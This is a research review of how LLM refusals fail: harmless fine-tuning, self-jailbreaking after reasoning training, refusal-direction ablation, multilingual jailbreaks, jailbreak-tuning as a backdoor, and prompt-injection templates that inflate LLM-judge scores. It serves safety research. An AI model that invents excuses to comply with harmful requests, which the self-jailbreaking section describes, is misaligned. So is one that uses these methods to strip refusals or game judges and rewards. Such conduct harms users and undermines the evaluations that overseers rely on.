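Fine-tuning might then do more damage in languages where refusals were already less secure. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) found this kind of uneven damage after fine-tuning Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. A safety classifier flagged 17.9% of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to MultiJail requests, up from 5.2% before, while the English rate showed no detectable change. The Korean rate rose just as much when the training data contained no Korean.

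The amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain the pattern, since the flagged rate in Swahili barely moved even though refusals there fell by 9 percentage points. The classifier also overestimated the damage. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and each found a rise only about 40% to 75% as large. The classifier also flagged more of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmless questions, so it was probably reacting partly to a change in style. Other studies that rely on an automatic judge could have the same problem.

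Teaching a model a new language can also weaken its refusals, even when all the training data is harmless. Lemofouet and colleagues describe 2025 work by Upadhayay and Behzadan that found this effect when fine-tuning on new or invented languages. Developers who adapt a model for an underserved language may therefore need to repeat its safety training.

### Which harmless examples do the most damage

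He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless examples that most resemble harmful ones from the model's point of view. One of their methods estimates how a training step on a harmless example z would affect the loss ℓ on a harmful example z′:

ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η · ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z′; θ)⟩

Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the harmless answer also makes the harmful one more likely. The researchers ranked examples by their gradient similarity to harmful answers minus their gradient similarity to safe answers to the same requests. A second method compared the model's internal activations instead.

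They then fine-tuned Llama 2, which had refused everything in the test, on sets of 100 examples.

| Training examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0% |
| The same number of list examples | 39.4% |
| The same number of maths examples | 56.3% |
| Random examples with the answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Ranked most harmful by gradients | 66.5% |
| Ranked most harmful by activations | 71.0% |
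| Ranked least harmful by gradients | 3.8% |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% |

The selected harmless examples, many of them lists or maths questions, weakened refusals as much as openly harmful ones did. Rewriting ordinary answers as lists raised the attack success rate from 13.0% to 55.5%, so the format mattered as well as the content. He and colleagues suggest that a model trained to open with the first item of a list becomes less likely to open with an apology. The examples chosen using Llama 2 also weakened refusals in Llama 3 and Gemma more than random examples did.

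Later results show that choosing fine-tuning examples carefully isn't enough to keep a model safe. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 100 random Alpaca examples, the attack success rate reached 76%. When they used the examples that He and colleagues' method ranked as least harmful, the rate was still 53%.

The evidence on maths is mixed. He et al. got a 41% success rate after training on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. In Cao et al.'s study, GSM8K weakened refusals in only one of eight models, whereas Alpaca weakened them in every run on the seven main models. The results might differ because He et al. updated all the weights, while Cao et al. used a gentler method for their maths runs.

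Similarity to the original safety data may matter too. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless data resembling the alignment data made models considerably easier to jailbreak. Perhaps such examples change how the model responds to the kinds of request it had learned to refuse.

### Learning rate, batch size and chance

As in the 2023 tests, a higher learning rate tends to do more damage. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵. Harmfulness peaked at batch sizes of 10 to 20 and with 50 to 100 selected examples. A study by He and colleagues also found batches of 10 and 20 much more harmful than batches of 50. This may be partly because smaller batches mean more updates. Five passes through 100 examples take 50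 steps with batches of 10 but only 10 with batches of 50.

The size of the weight change doesn't fully explain why refusals weaken. When Nikkumbh and colleagues altered Tiny Aya's weights at random by as much as fine-tuning had, they detected no rise in flagged Korean answers. Applying a quarter of the fine-tuning update raised the rate by 4 points without a detectable fall in the model's score on ordinary tasks.

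Chance also affects how much fine-tuning weakens refusals. When Cao and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with three random seeds, compliance with harmful requests differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that researchers usually run such experiments only once, and that studies disagree even on whether more passes through the data make a model less safe.

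### Self-jailbreaking after reasoning training

Training a model to reason about maths or code can also lead it to invent excuses for answering harmful requests, as Yong and Bach (2025) found in *Self-Jailbreaking*. Similarly, if a user asked the film model for an ending, it might write that the answer would spoil the film, assume that the user had probably seen it, though the user never said so, and then reveal the ending.

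The original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. After reasoning training, they complied with 60% to 95%, though the threshold for counting an answer as harmful was fairly low. Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed reasoning that contained at least one such excuse. The models could still recognize harm, since they labelled 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked.

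Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses mattered by stopping one model's reasoning at each excuse and generating a different sentence in its place. The excuses shifted the model's internal activations towards compliance and away from perceiving harm, while the replacements had almost no effect. Artificially strengthening the perception of harm after an excuse restored many of the refusals.

Yong and Bach contrast this with forgetting, which they say simply suppresses a model's refusals. Cao and colleagues' results make the contrast look smaller, because ordinary fine-tuned models also still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Written reasoning may just make it easier to see that a model can recognize harm without refusing.

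The excuses can't explain all of the damage, since many harmful answers came without one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) found that switching on written reasoning in four Qwen3 models raised the rate of unsafe answers by only 2 to 9 points. This suggests that the training may do more harm than the reasoning itself, although Qwen3 isn't among the models that changed so drastically in the other study.

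Yong and Bach restored refusals in one model by adding just 50 examples of reasoning about safety to its 1,000 science and maths training examples. The model then refused over 95% of harmful requests without losing reasoning ability, though about 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for complying.

### Methods that preserve refusals

A developer can limit which weights change by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Another method, ASAM, steers training towards solutions that small changes in the weights would hardly affect. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on Alpaca data to compare both methods with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. Before fine-tuning, the model had an attack success rate of 6.2% and scored 68.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

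| Method | Attack success, 100 examples | Attack success, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |

LoRA protected the model well in short training but much less in long training. Cao and colleagues' results fit this pattern. LoRA training on 1,600 everyday instructions or coding examples raised Llama 3.1's compliance from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%. The MMLU scores also show that the settings for full fine-tuning were harsh. Compared with the 25% expected from guessing, the model's score after 5,000 examples shows that it had lost much of its general ability as well as its refusals.

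In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people, freezing only the lowest layers worked better than any other method they tried except retraining on old data. Even so, it raised accuracy on the old questions only from 11% to 44%.

Other methods use examples of refusals during training. Nikkumbh and colleagues compared two of them, both using 47 refusals written by the original model. SafeGrad adjusts each update to conflict less with the refusals. It cut the rise in flagged Korean answers from 12.7 points to 4.4, with no detectable increase in refusals of harmless English requests. Mixing five copies of the 47 refusals into the training data reduced the rise further, but the model then refused more harmless requests.

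Developers can also repair a model afterwards. In Guo and colleagues' tests, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The models mostly kept their other abilities, though one lost 11 points on a reading test. The attack success rate doesn't measure whether a repaired model also refuses requests that it should answer.

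A safety prompt can help during training or when people use the model. Latif and colleagues describe an earlier method called "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", in which the developer fine-tunes without the prompt and adds it afterwards. Their own method uses the prompt only in training, because users of open models may leave it out. It repeatedly makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their answers with the prompt in place, and moves the weights towards the better copies while pulling them back towards their starting values. With only 30 training requests, it made a small reasoning model safer and largely preserved its maths ability. But the same AI judge scored both the training and the final test, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge.

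Cao and colleagues propose using their probe to check fine-tuned models. It can rank versions of one model by how much their refusals have weakened if it is read just before the answer begins, and this doesn't require generating or judging any answers. The probe could also serve as a monitor that keeps working after a customer fine-tunes the model, if it is read at the end of the request. The monitor would need further work first, because it flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, even in the original models.

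## Whether different jailbreaks exploit the same weakness inside the model

Fine-tuning on harmless data seems to leave a model able to recognize harmful requests but less likely to refuse them. Direct prompts and translation might have the same effect. If so, all three would defeat the same fragile mechanism, which turns the recognition of harm into a refusal, and strengthening it would make the model more resistant to all of them.

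The claim that different jailbreaks exploit the same weakness combines several ideas that researchers have mostly tested separately. One is that a refusal depends on the first few words of the answer. Another is that it depends on a single direction in the model's internal activations, which would have to be the same in every language for the claim to cover translation jailbreaks. Most of these tests need access to a model's internals, so researchers ran them on open models, many of which are now old.

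### The first few words of the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety alignment "shallow" if it mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's output. They argue that this one flaw explains why models are vulnerable to optimized suffixes, repeated sampling, fine-tuning and attacks that supply the start of an answer, but they don't include translation among these attacks.

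Suppose the film model refuses a request for an ending at the first word with probability 0.99. If it starts to comply instead, it later breaks off and refuses with probability 0.02. A plain request therefore gets the ending with probability 0.01 × 0.98, or about 1%. A prefix prompt that makes the model start with a compliant opening avoids the first chance of refusal, which raises the probability to 98%.

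The same two numbers can explain why fine-tuning works so quickly. The fine-tuning penalty, −log p, is 4.6 for the first word of a compliant answer (p = 0.01) and only 0.02 for the next (p = 0.98). The gradient on each word's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it is about 50 times larger at the first word. If a few training steps lower the probability of refusal at the first word from 0.99 to 0.10, the model reveals the ending 88% of the time (0.90 × 0.98), even with the second number unchanged.

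To see whether real models follow this pattern, Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their pretrained versions. They fed each pair harmful answers and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. The differences were large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

Making the pretrained models begin their replies with a refusal phrase lowered Llama 2's harmfulness rate from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's from 85% to between 1% and 14%. This shows that safety training could reduce harmful replies by changing only their opening, because refusals in ordinary text usually continue as refusals. The token-by-token comparison is better evidence that safety training does work this way.

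Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has started to comply. People who write example answers for training rarely start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful text that the reward model would penalize.

The toy case exaggerates how much a model's resistance depends on the opening of its answer. When the researchers supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded on Llama 2 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens it succeeded 57% of the time. Even then, the model gave no harmful answer to 43% of the requests, so some of its resistance came after the opening.

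Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate against Llama 2 from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The training loss was highest at the first tokens, and the model's predictions also changed most at those tokens.

### Deepening the refusals and protecting the opening

If shallow safety training causes these failures, deeper training should prevent them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. They often placed the refusal after the start of a harmful answer so that the model learned to stop partway. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities.

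| Attack | Original Llama 2 | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model remained almost as helpful. Half of the safety training used ordinary refusals with no harmful beginning, so greater depth may not explain the whole improvement. The model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, which can lower the second number in the toy case as well as the first.

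Another experiment protected the opening while a customer fine-tuned the model. The researchers multiplied the training push on each token by

w = 2σ(β · (log p₀ − log p))

where p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model give that token, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strict the limit is. The weight starts at 1. Once training has made a token 7.4 times as likely as before, the weight falls to 0.04 if β is 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens. With β at 0.1, the setting for later tokens, it only falls to 0.90.

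This change cut the success rate of fine-tuning on harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6% on Llama 2, and that of the obedience attack from 79.5% to 8.1%. After training on harmless dialogue summaries, the rate of harmful responses was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were of similar quality. The protected model learned less from training on school maths, however. These results are good evidence that fine-tuning removed these models' refusals mainly by changing the opening tokens of their responses.

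Later work suggests that shallowness depends on how developers train a model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) organizes safety training in stages. This raised a measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. The models also better resisted attacks that supply the opening of the response.

A model whose refusals are shallow can still detect harm well after the opening of its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal of harmfulness grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal is much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer, so researchers can read it best by inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn.

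None of this explains why translating a request can jailbreak a model. A request in Zulu does not supply a compliant opening for the answer, so something else must make the model less likely to begin with a refusal.

### A direction for refusal

A model's activations at one layer and one token mark a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space is a particular combination of the numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that controls refusal. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

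r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Suppose the film model has only two activations. Questions about tickets average (1, 4) and requests for endings average (6, 4), so r, the difference between them, is (5, 0). This difference could exist without the model using it, so the researchers tested the model both by removing r and by adding it. Removing r turns a request for an ending from (6, 4) into (0, 4), and the model should now answer it. Adding r turns a ticket question from (1, 4) into (6, 4), and the model should refuse it.

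Both tests worked on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. The models mostly stopped refusing 100 harmful requests when the direction was removed, and refused harmless requests when it was added. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly affected scores on general knowledge and maths but lowered them on a test of truthfulness.

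One result fits less well with the idea that a single direction controls refusal. When Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama 2 7B so that it could no longer represent this direction, the model complied with 79.9% of a set of harmful requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with the default system prompt. If every refusal depended on this direction, the system prompt should have made little difference. The researchers also caution that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

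In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients instead of averaged activations to find directions that control refusal. In every model they tested, they found groups of up to five perpendicular directions. Any mixture of a group's directions with positive weights also controlled refusal, so each group defines a cone of such directions.

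Perpendicular directions can still belong to the same mechanism, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions where removing one left the strength of the others unchanged throughout the network, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions made jailbreaking more successful, and removing four or more worked better than removing the direction found by averaging. This is evidence for several mechanisms, but the researchers optimized all the directions towards the same target answers and may have missed mechanisms that differ more.

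The directions may still have much in common. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request breaks a safety policy and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but adding any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features, with additional features that shape the style of each refusal.

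Recognizing harm and refusing may also be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reports that Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal shortly afterwards, in a different direction. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. So one jailbreak could work by keeping the model from recognizing harm, while another could suppress the refusal even when the model recognizes it.

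### Do different prompts have the same internal effect?

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared 24 types of jailbreak in Vicuna 13B, an older open model that is easy to jailbreak. Most came from the 2023 study by Wei and colleagues. For each type, Ball and colleagues measured how adding the jailbreak to a request changed the model's activations, and averaged the changes into a "jailbreak vector". The vectors of the more effective types mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, so they pointed in related but clearly different directions.

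The researchers then subtracted one jailbreak type's vector while the model responded to jailbreaks of another type. They used 240 previously successful jailbreaks, 20 from each of 12 types. Subtracting the vector for refusal suppression left only one of the 240 working, while subtracting a random vector of the same size left 189 working.

Another control weakens this apparently strong evidence for a shared mechanism. Translating requests into Italian almost never jailbroke Vicuna, yet subtracting the Italian vector left only 91 of the 240 jailbreaks working. Ball and colleagues treat that reduction as noise, but it was much larger than the reduction from subtracting a random vector. Part of the effect may therefore come from subtracting any vector that represents a real change to a prompt.

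The researchers also measured how strongly Vicuna represented each request as harmful. For most effective jailbreaks, this signal was much weaker than for the plain request, which suggests that these jailbreaks hide the harm. But the signal often stayed high when the prompt asked for an encyclopedia article, which succeeded 67% of the time, or for a structured data format, which succeeded 26% of the time. Removing vowels or swapping letters for symbols nearly erased the signal but succeeded less than 20% of the time, apparently because Vicuna often couldn't understand the request.

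These exceptions match the two explanations from 2023 only loosely. Ball and colleagues suggest that the model may have detected the harm but never learned to refuse in an unusual format, or that its training to follow instructions outweighed the harm signal. Their measurements couldn't distinguish between these two possibilities. Ball and colleagues also left out Base64 and low-resource languages, so the similarity they found applies mainly to prompts in readable English.

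Optimized suffixes seem to work like prompts that hide harm. Arditi and colleagues found that one suffix, tested on the small model Qwen 1.8B, reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request. The parts of the network that normally contribute most to this direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. A random suffix had no such effect. This result may not hold for other suffixes or models.

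Jailbreaks may also exploit a shared weakness in how safety training changes the model's weights. In an artificial setting where researchers could control every kind of input, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* found that this change acted mainly on unsafe requests and had little effect on the activations that jailbreaks produced. Many different jailbreaks could avoid the change in this way, so they don't need to resemble one another to exploit the same weakness.

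### The refusal direction in other languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a refusal direction found in English also controls refusals in other languages. The researchers translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and used several open models. Removing the English direction made the models comply far more often in every language. Directions found in German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more.

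Yoruba was the exception. Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of the Yoruba requests, and removing the English direction raised this to 87%. Adding the direction lowered compliance to 0% in most languages but only to 28% in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues propose that translated requests succeed despite a shared direction because models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. Their separation scores only partly support this. In Llama 3.1, harmful and harmless requests were better separated in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German.

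Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language they calculated the difference r′ between harmful and harmless requests, then measured how much of the English direction r it contained:

retained signal = 100% × (r′ · r) / (r · r)

If r is (10, 0) and r′ is (0.6, 5), the language retains 6% of the English signal. The model still represents the two kinds of request differently, but nearly all of the difference is perpendicular to r. In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, almost every result was below 10%, and several were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%, and native speakers also judged that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili.

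Both findings can be true, because a model could use one direction for refusals in every language even if harmful requests in Twi rarely activate it. Removing the direction tests whether refusals depend on it, while the retained signal shows whether harmful requests activate it. However, Oppong and colleagues only observed activations, without changing them. They also warn that models sometimes split Amharic text so badly that the splitting may distort the measurement.

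Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the removal tests on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests.

| Language of the request | Unmodified model | English direction removed | Belarusian direction removed | Tajik direction removed | Bashkir direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
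| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | 93.2% | 33.2% | 5.9% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 71.9% | 43.9% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 92.0% | 84.6% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 72.2% |

The model rarely refused in Bashkir or Tajik, but its few refusals depended largely on the English direction. Removing that direction cut refusals from 12% to 2% of requests in Bashkir and from 8% to 1% in Tajik. This supports the idea that the direction is shared but requests in some languages seldom activate it.

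Adding the English direction restored refusals almost fully in Belarusian, where compliance fell from 25% to 1%. Compliance only fell to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, so weak activation can't be the whole problem there, and some later step in the model must also work less well in those languages.

Directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik were much less effective, probably because averaging can't isolate refusal in a language where the model hardly ever refuses. Ivanova concludes that these directions don't reliably control refusals in any language. That is slightly too strong, since removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%. The study covers only one model, and Ivanova checked the machine translations by relying on knowledge of related languages.

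Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, offer causal evidence from individual neurons. In each of six languages, they found the neurons that responded most strongly to unsafe requests, then kept those that appeared in all six lists. These shared neurons made up 0.12% of the neurons they analysed in Qwen3-8B and 0.15% in Llama 3.1 8B. Silencing them raised the average attack success rate on MultiJail from 16% to 69% in Qwen3 and from 27% to 72% in Llama. Silencing the same number of random neurons changed the rate by less than three percentage points.

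Xie and colleagues also applied safety training to only the shared neurons, which lowered Llama's attack success rate in Bengali from 66% to 11%. Bengali was the only one of the six languages with little training text by MultiJail's definition, so the result doesn't contradict the weak connections that Oppong and colleagues found in Twi or Hausa. Translation therefore seems to bypass a safety mechanism that languages partly share, often by failing to activate it, whereas a successful suffix suppresses a signal that the English request would have produced.

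### Fine-tuning on jailbreak prompts

An attacker can combine jailbreak prompts with fine-tuning by training a model on harmful requests that contain a jailbreak prompt. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) compares this method, called jailbreak-tuning, with prompting alone and fine-tuning alone on GPT-4, which is now outdated. The most powerful attack was to train on jailbreak prompts and then use the same kind of prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data, adding a jailbreak prompt to requests also made a model more harmful.

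These results show that the attacks reinforce each other, which could happen whether they exploit the same weakness or different ones. Suppose the film model refuses whenever its refusal score is above zero, and a request for an ending scores 4. If a jailbreak prompt subtracts 3 and fine-tuning subtracts 2, the model answers only when both are used. The same would happen if the model had two separate barriers and each attack removed one.

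After jailbreak-tuning, harmful requests rarely succeeded without the jailbreak prompt. If the training had lowered one refusal score for all requests, many of these plain requests should have succeeded too. Instead, the model learned to comply when the jailbreak prompt was present, so the prompt worked as a backdoor, much like the secret trigger in the 2023 fine-tuning study.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals in general, as training on ten openly harmful examples did, or only for one form of request. The second case is hard to explain as the loss of a single thin mechanism, because the model still refuses plain requests.

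## Answers written to raise an LLM judge's score

An attacker submits an answer written to make an LLM judge score it higher than it deserves or prefer it to a better answer. The answer does not have to contain anything harmful. An inflated score can have real consequences because researchers use LLM judges to rank chatbots, developers use the scores as rewards in training, and education researchers have tried the judges on school exams.

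### How a judge reads an answer

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a judge as a function

R = P_θ(X, C)

where X is the set of answers, C is the context, including the instructions and grading criteria, and R is the result. Given one answer, the judge scores it. Given two, it picks the better one, and given more, it ranks them.

Suppose a film school has a judge score students' reviews from 1 to 5. The judge is a language model, so it assigns a probability to each score before it writes one. If the school can see these probabilities, it can average over the possible scores instead of taking only the one the judge writes. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, write this expected score as

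s = Σ k · P(k | x, d)

where x is the review, d is the context and k runs over the possible scores. If the judge gives a dull review probabilities of 10%, 60%, 20%, 8% and 2% for the scores 1 to 5, its expected score is 2.32. If a sentence added to the review changes these to 0%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the score rises to 4.65, although the review is no better.

The added sentence could be a prompt injection, such as an order to award full marks. Obeying it would conflict with the judge's task of assessing the text, a conflict similar to the competing objectives behind many jailbreaks.

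Judges that compare two answers tend to favour one position, so careful operators ask twice and average:

p = ½ · [F(A, B) + 1 − F(B, A)]

F(A, B) is the probability that the judge prefers A when A comes first, and p is the resulting probability that A is better.

### The objective shared with jailbreaks

A typical automated jailbreak searches for a prompt x′ that maximizes

p(compliant opening | x′)

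An attack on a judge searches for an answer r that maximizes

p(top score | q, m, r)

where q is the question and m the grading criteria. When the judge compares two answers, the target is the token that names the attacker's answer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, define the attacker's goal in this way. In both cases the attacker changes the input to make chosen output tokens more likely, so a search program built for jailbreaks can work on judges once someone gives it a new target.

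Unlike a jailbreak, an attack on a judge has no refusal to overcome, because scoring answers is the judge's job. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore gives it no obvious protection. The attacker also controls less of the input. Li and colleagues assume that attackers can put anything into their own answer, but can't change the judge's instructions or weights, or see the rival answer when the judge compares two. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) treats tampering with the judge's instructions as a separate attack, since it requires access to the grading system.

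Transfer, meaning that an attack developed on one model also works on others, is especially important for attacks on judges. A student handing in an exam gets one try and may not know which model will grade it, whereas someone jailbreaking a chatbot can usually read the reply and try again.

### A few words that raise any score

Raina and colleagues looked for a phrase that would raise the score of any text, the equivalent of a universal jailbreak. They assumed that the attacker couldn't access the real judge, so they searched for the phrase on a small open model, FlanT5-XL, and then tried it on larger models. They added words from an English word list, one at a time, to the end of a few dozen sample texts, kept the word that raised the average score most, and then repeated this to find the next word.

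The table shows how four-word phrases affected FlanT5-XL itself. The researchers searched for a separate phrase for each row and each way of judging.

| What the model judged | Score from 1 to 5, without the phrase | Score with the phrase | Chance of winning a comparison, without the phrase | Chance with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 3.73 | 4.74 | 50% | 51.3% |
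| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 | 4.35 | 50% | 57.1% |
| Dialogue replies, overall quality | 2.93 | 4.63 | 50% | 53.9% |
| Dialogue replies, continuity | 3.02 | 4.32 | 50% | 54.1% |

Scores rose close to the maximum, but the chance of winning a comparison barely changed. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase only has to push a single score into a range where the model behaves oddly, while in a comparison it has to work against any other text. They therefore recommend comparisons, although comparing every pair of 16 summaries in both orders takes 240 calls to the judge and scoring them takes only 16.

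The scoring phrases also transferred to Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, all now outdated. They worked on nearly every judge that rated the continuity of dialogue, but had mixed success on summaries and less effect when the more powerful models rated overall quality.

### Eight hand-written templates

Li and colleagues built RobustJudge, a program that automatically runs attacks on LLM judges and defences against those attacks. An earlier version of their study covered 15 attacks, seven defences and 12 judges, and the current version adds newer models such as GPT-5. The tasks included translation, summarizing, writing code and answering questions that need specialist knowledge.

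Eight of the attacks are heuristic, meaning that each applies a fixed, hand-written template without searching against the target. Most come from earlier work on prompt injection:

- The naive attack adds a plain request for a high score. Li and colleagues take it from a 2023 article by Rich Harang on securing applications against prompt injection.
- The escape-character attack uses special characters to set the request apart from the answer, as in Riley Goodside's early demonstrations on GPT-3.
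- Context ignoring tells the judge to drop its criteria and use new ones. Branch and colleagues and Perez and Ribeiro both studied this method in 2022.
- Fake completion makes it look as though the grading is already finished. It comes from Simon Willison, who argued in 2023 that putting markers around untrusted text doesn't stop injections.
- Fake reasoning adds praise that reads like the judge's own assessment. Its source is a 2024 study by Shi and colleagues of attacks on judges.
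- The combined attack joins several of these templates, following a 2024 benchmark of prompt injection by Liu, Jia and colleagues.
- The empty attack submits a response stripped of its content.
- The long-suffix attack pads the answer with irrelevant text.

Li and colleagues cite no earlier source for the last two. The empty attack resembles the "null model" of Zheng and colleagues, who found in 2024 that giving the same irrelevant response to every question could often win on popular chatbot benchmarks.

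Some of the templates also closely resemble jailbreaks. Like context ignoring, many of the role-play prompts that users shared in 2023 told the model to ignore earlier instructions. Fake completion and fake reasoning resemble prefix injection because they make a favourable verdict look like the natural continuation of the text.

The combined attack was the most effective template. On machine translation, averaged over four judges, it succeeded 94.55% of the time when the judges scored answers one at a time and 51.06% when they compared pairs. Li and colleagues explain that the combined attack can succeed if any one of its parts works, which is also one reason combined jailbreaks did so well against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

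### What counts as success

The 94.55% doesn't mean that the judges gave nearly every answer full marks. Li and colleagues wanted to exclude cases in which an attack happened to improve the answer, so they also measured each answer's quality with an automatic metric that runs from 0 to 1. For an answer whose score out of 10 changes from s to s′ and whose measured quality changes from e to e′, they calculate

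d = 0.1 × (s′ − s) − (e′ − e)

and count any d above zero as a success. If the judge gives a translation 3 out of 10 both before and after the attack, but the added text lowers the measured quality from 0.40 to 0.35, then d is 0.05 and the attack has succeeded without changing the score.

The average size of d therefore matters as much as the success rate. Seven attacks on GPT-5 had an average success rate of 82.8%, but an average d of only 0.12, or about one point out of 10. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was more vulnerable, with an average success rate of 92.1% and an average d of 0.26. The context-ignoring attack had a d of 0.86 on that model, so it moved many answers from near the bottom of the scale to near the top.

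Maloyan and Namiot used a stricter measure, counting an attack as successful only if it changed the score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison. A simple injected command still succeeded 58% to 67% of the time on three small open models, and about 30% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now outdated. Attacks tuned to a judge by automated search succeeded 74% of the time on the weakest open model.

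When judges compare two answers, Li and colleagues count how often they fail to choose the better reference answer, with the pair shown in both orders. A judge that always chose the first answer would fail 50% of the time, so an average of 51.06% could mean either that some judges obeyed the injected text or that they could no longer compare the answers. The average also hides large differences between judges. In the earlier version of the study, the combined attack succeeded in 3% of comparisons on Llama 3.3 70B and 72% on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

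The wording of the judge's instructions also affects how often attacks succeed. With three widely used instruction templates, the combined attack's average success rate in pairwise comparisons was only 20% to 27% against four small judges, and no template was the safest for all four. Fake completion succeeded against Mistral 7B 37.5% of the time with a minimal template and 96.25% of the time with a more detailed one from a popular benchmark.

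Li and colleagues then swapped parts of the detailed template one at a time to find a safer version, which cut the 96.25% to 14.17%. The new template mainly helped the judges that had been most vulnerable. On OpenChat 3.5, the judge used to optimize it, the average success rate of three attacks was 6.1% with the new template and 2.1% with the original, although Li and colleagues say that the new one consistently beat the existing templates.

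### Search methods borrowed from jailbreaking

The other seven attacks are optimization-based, meaning that they use an algorithm to improve the text. Four began as ways to find jailbreaks:

- PAIR has one language model rewrite the text repeatedly, using the target's responses as feedback.
- TAP explores several rewrites at once and drops the weak ones.
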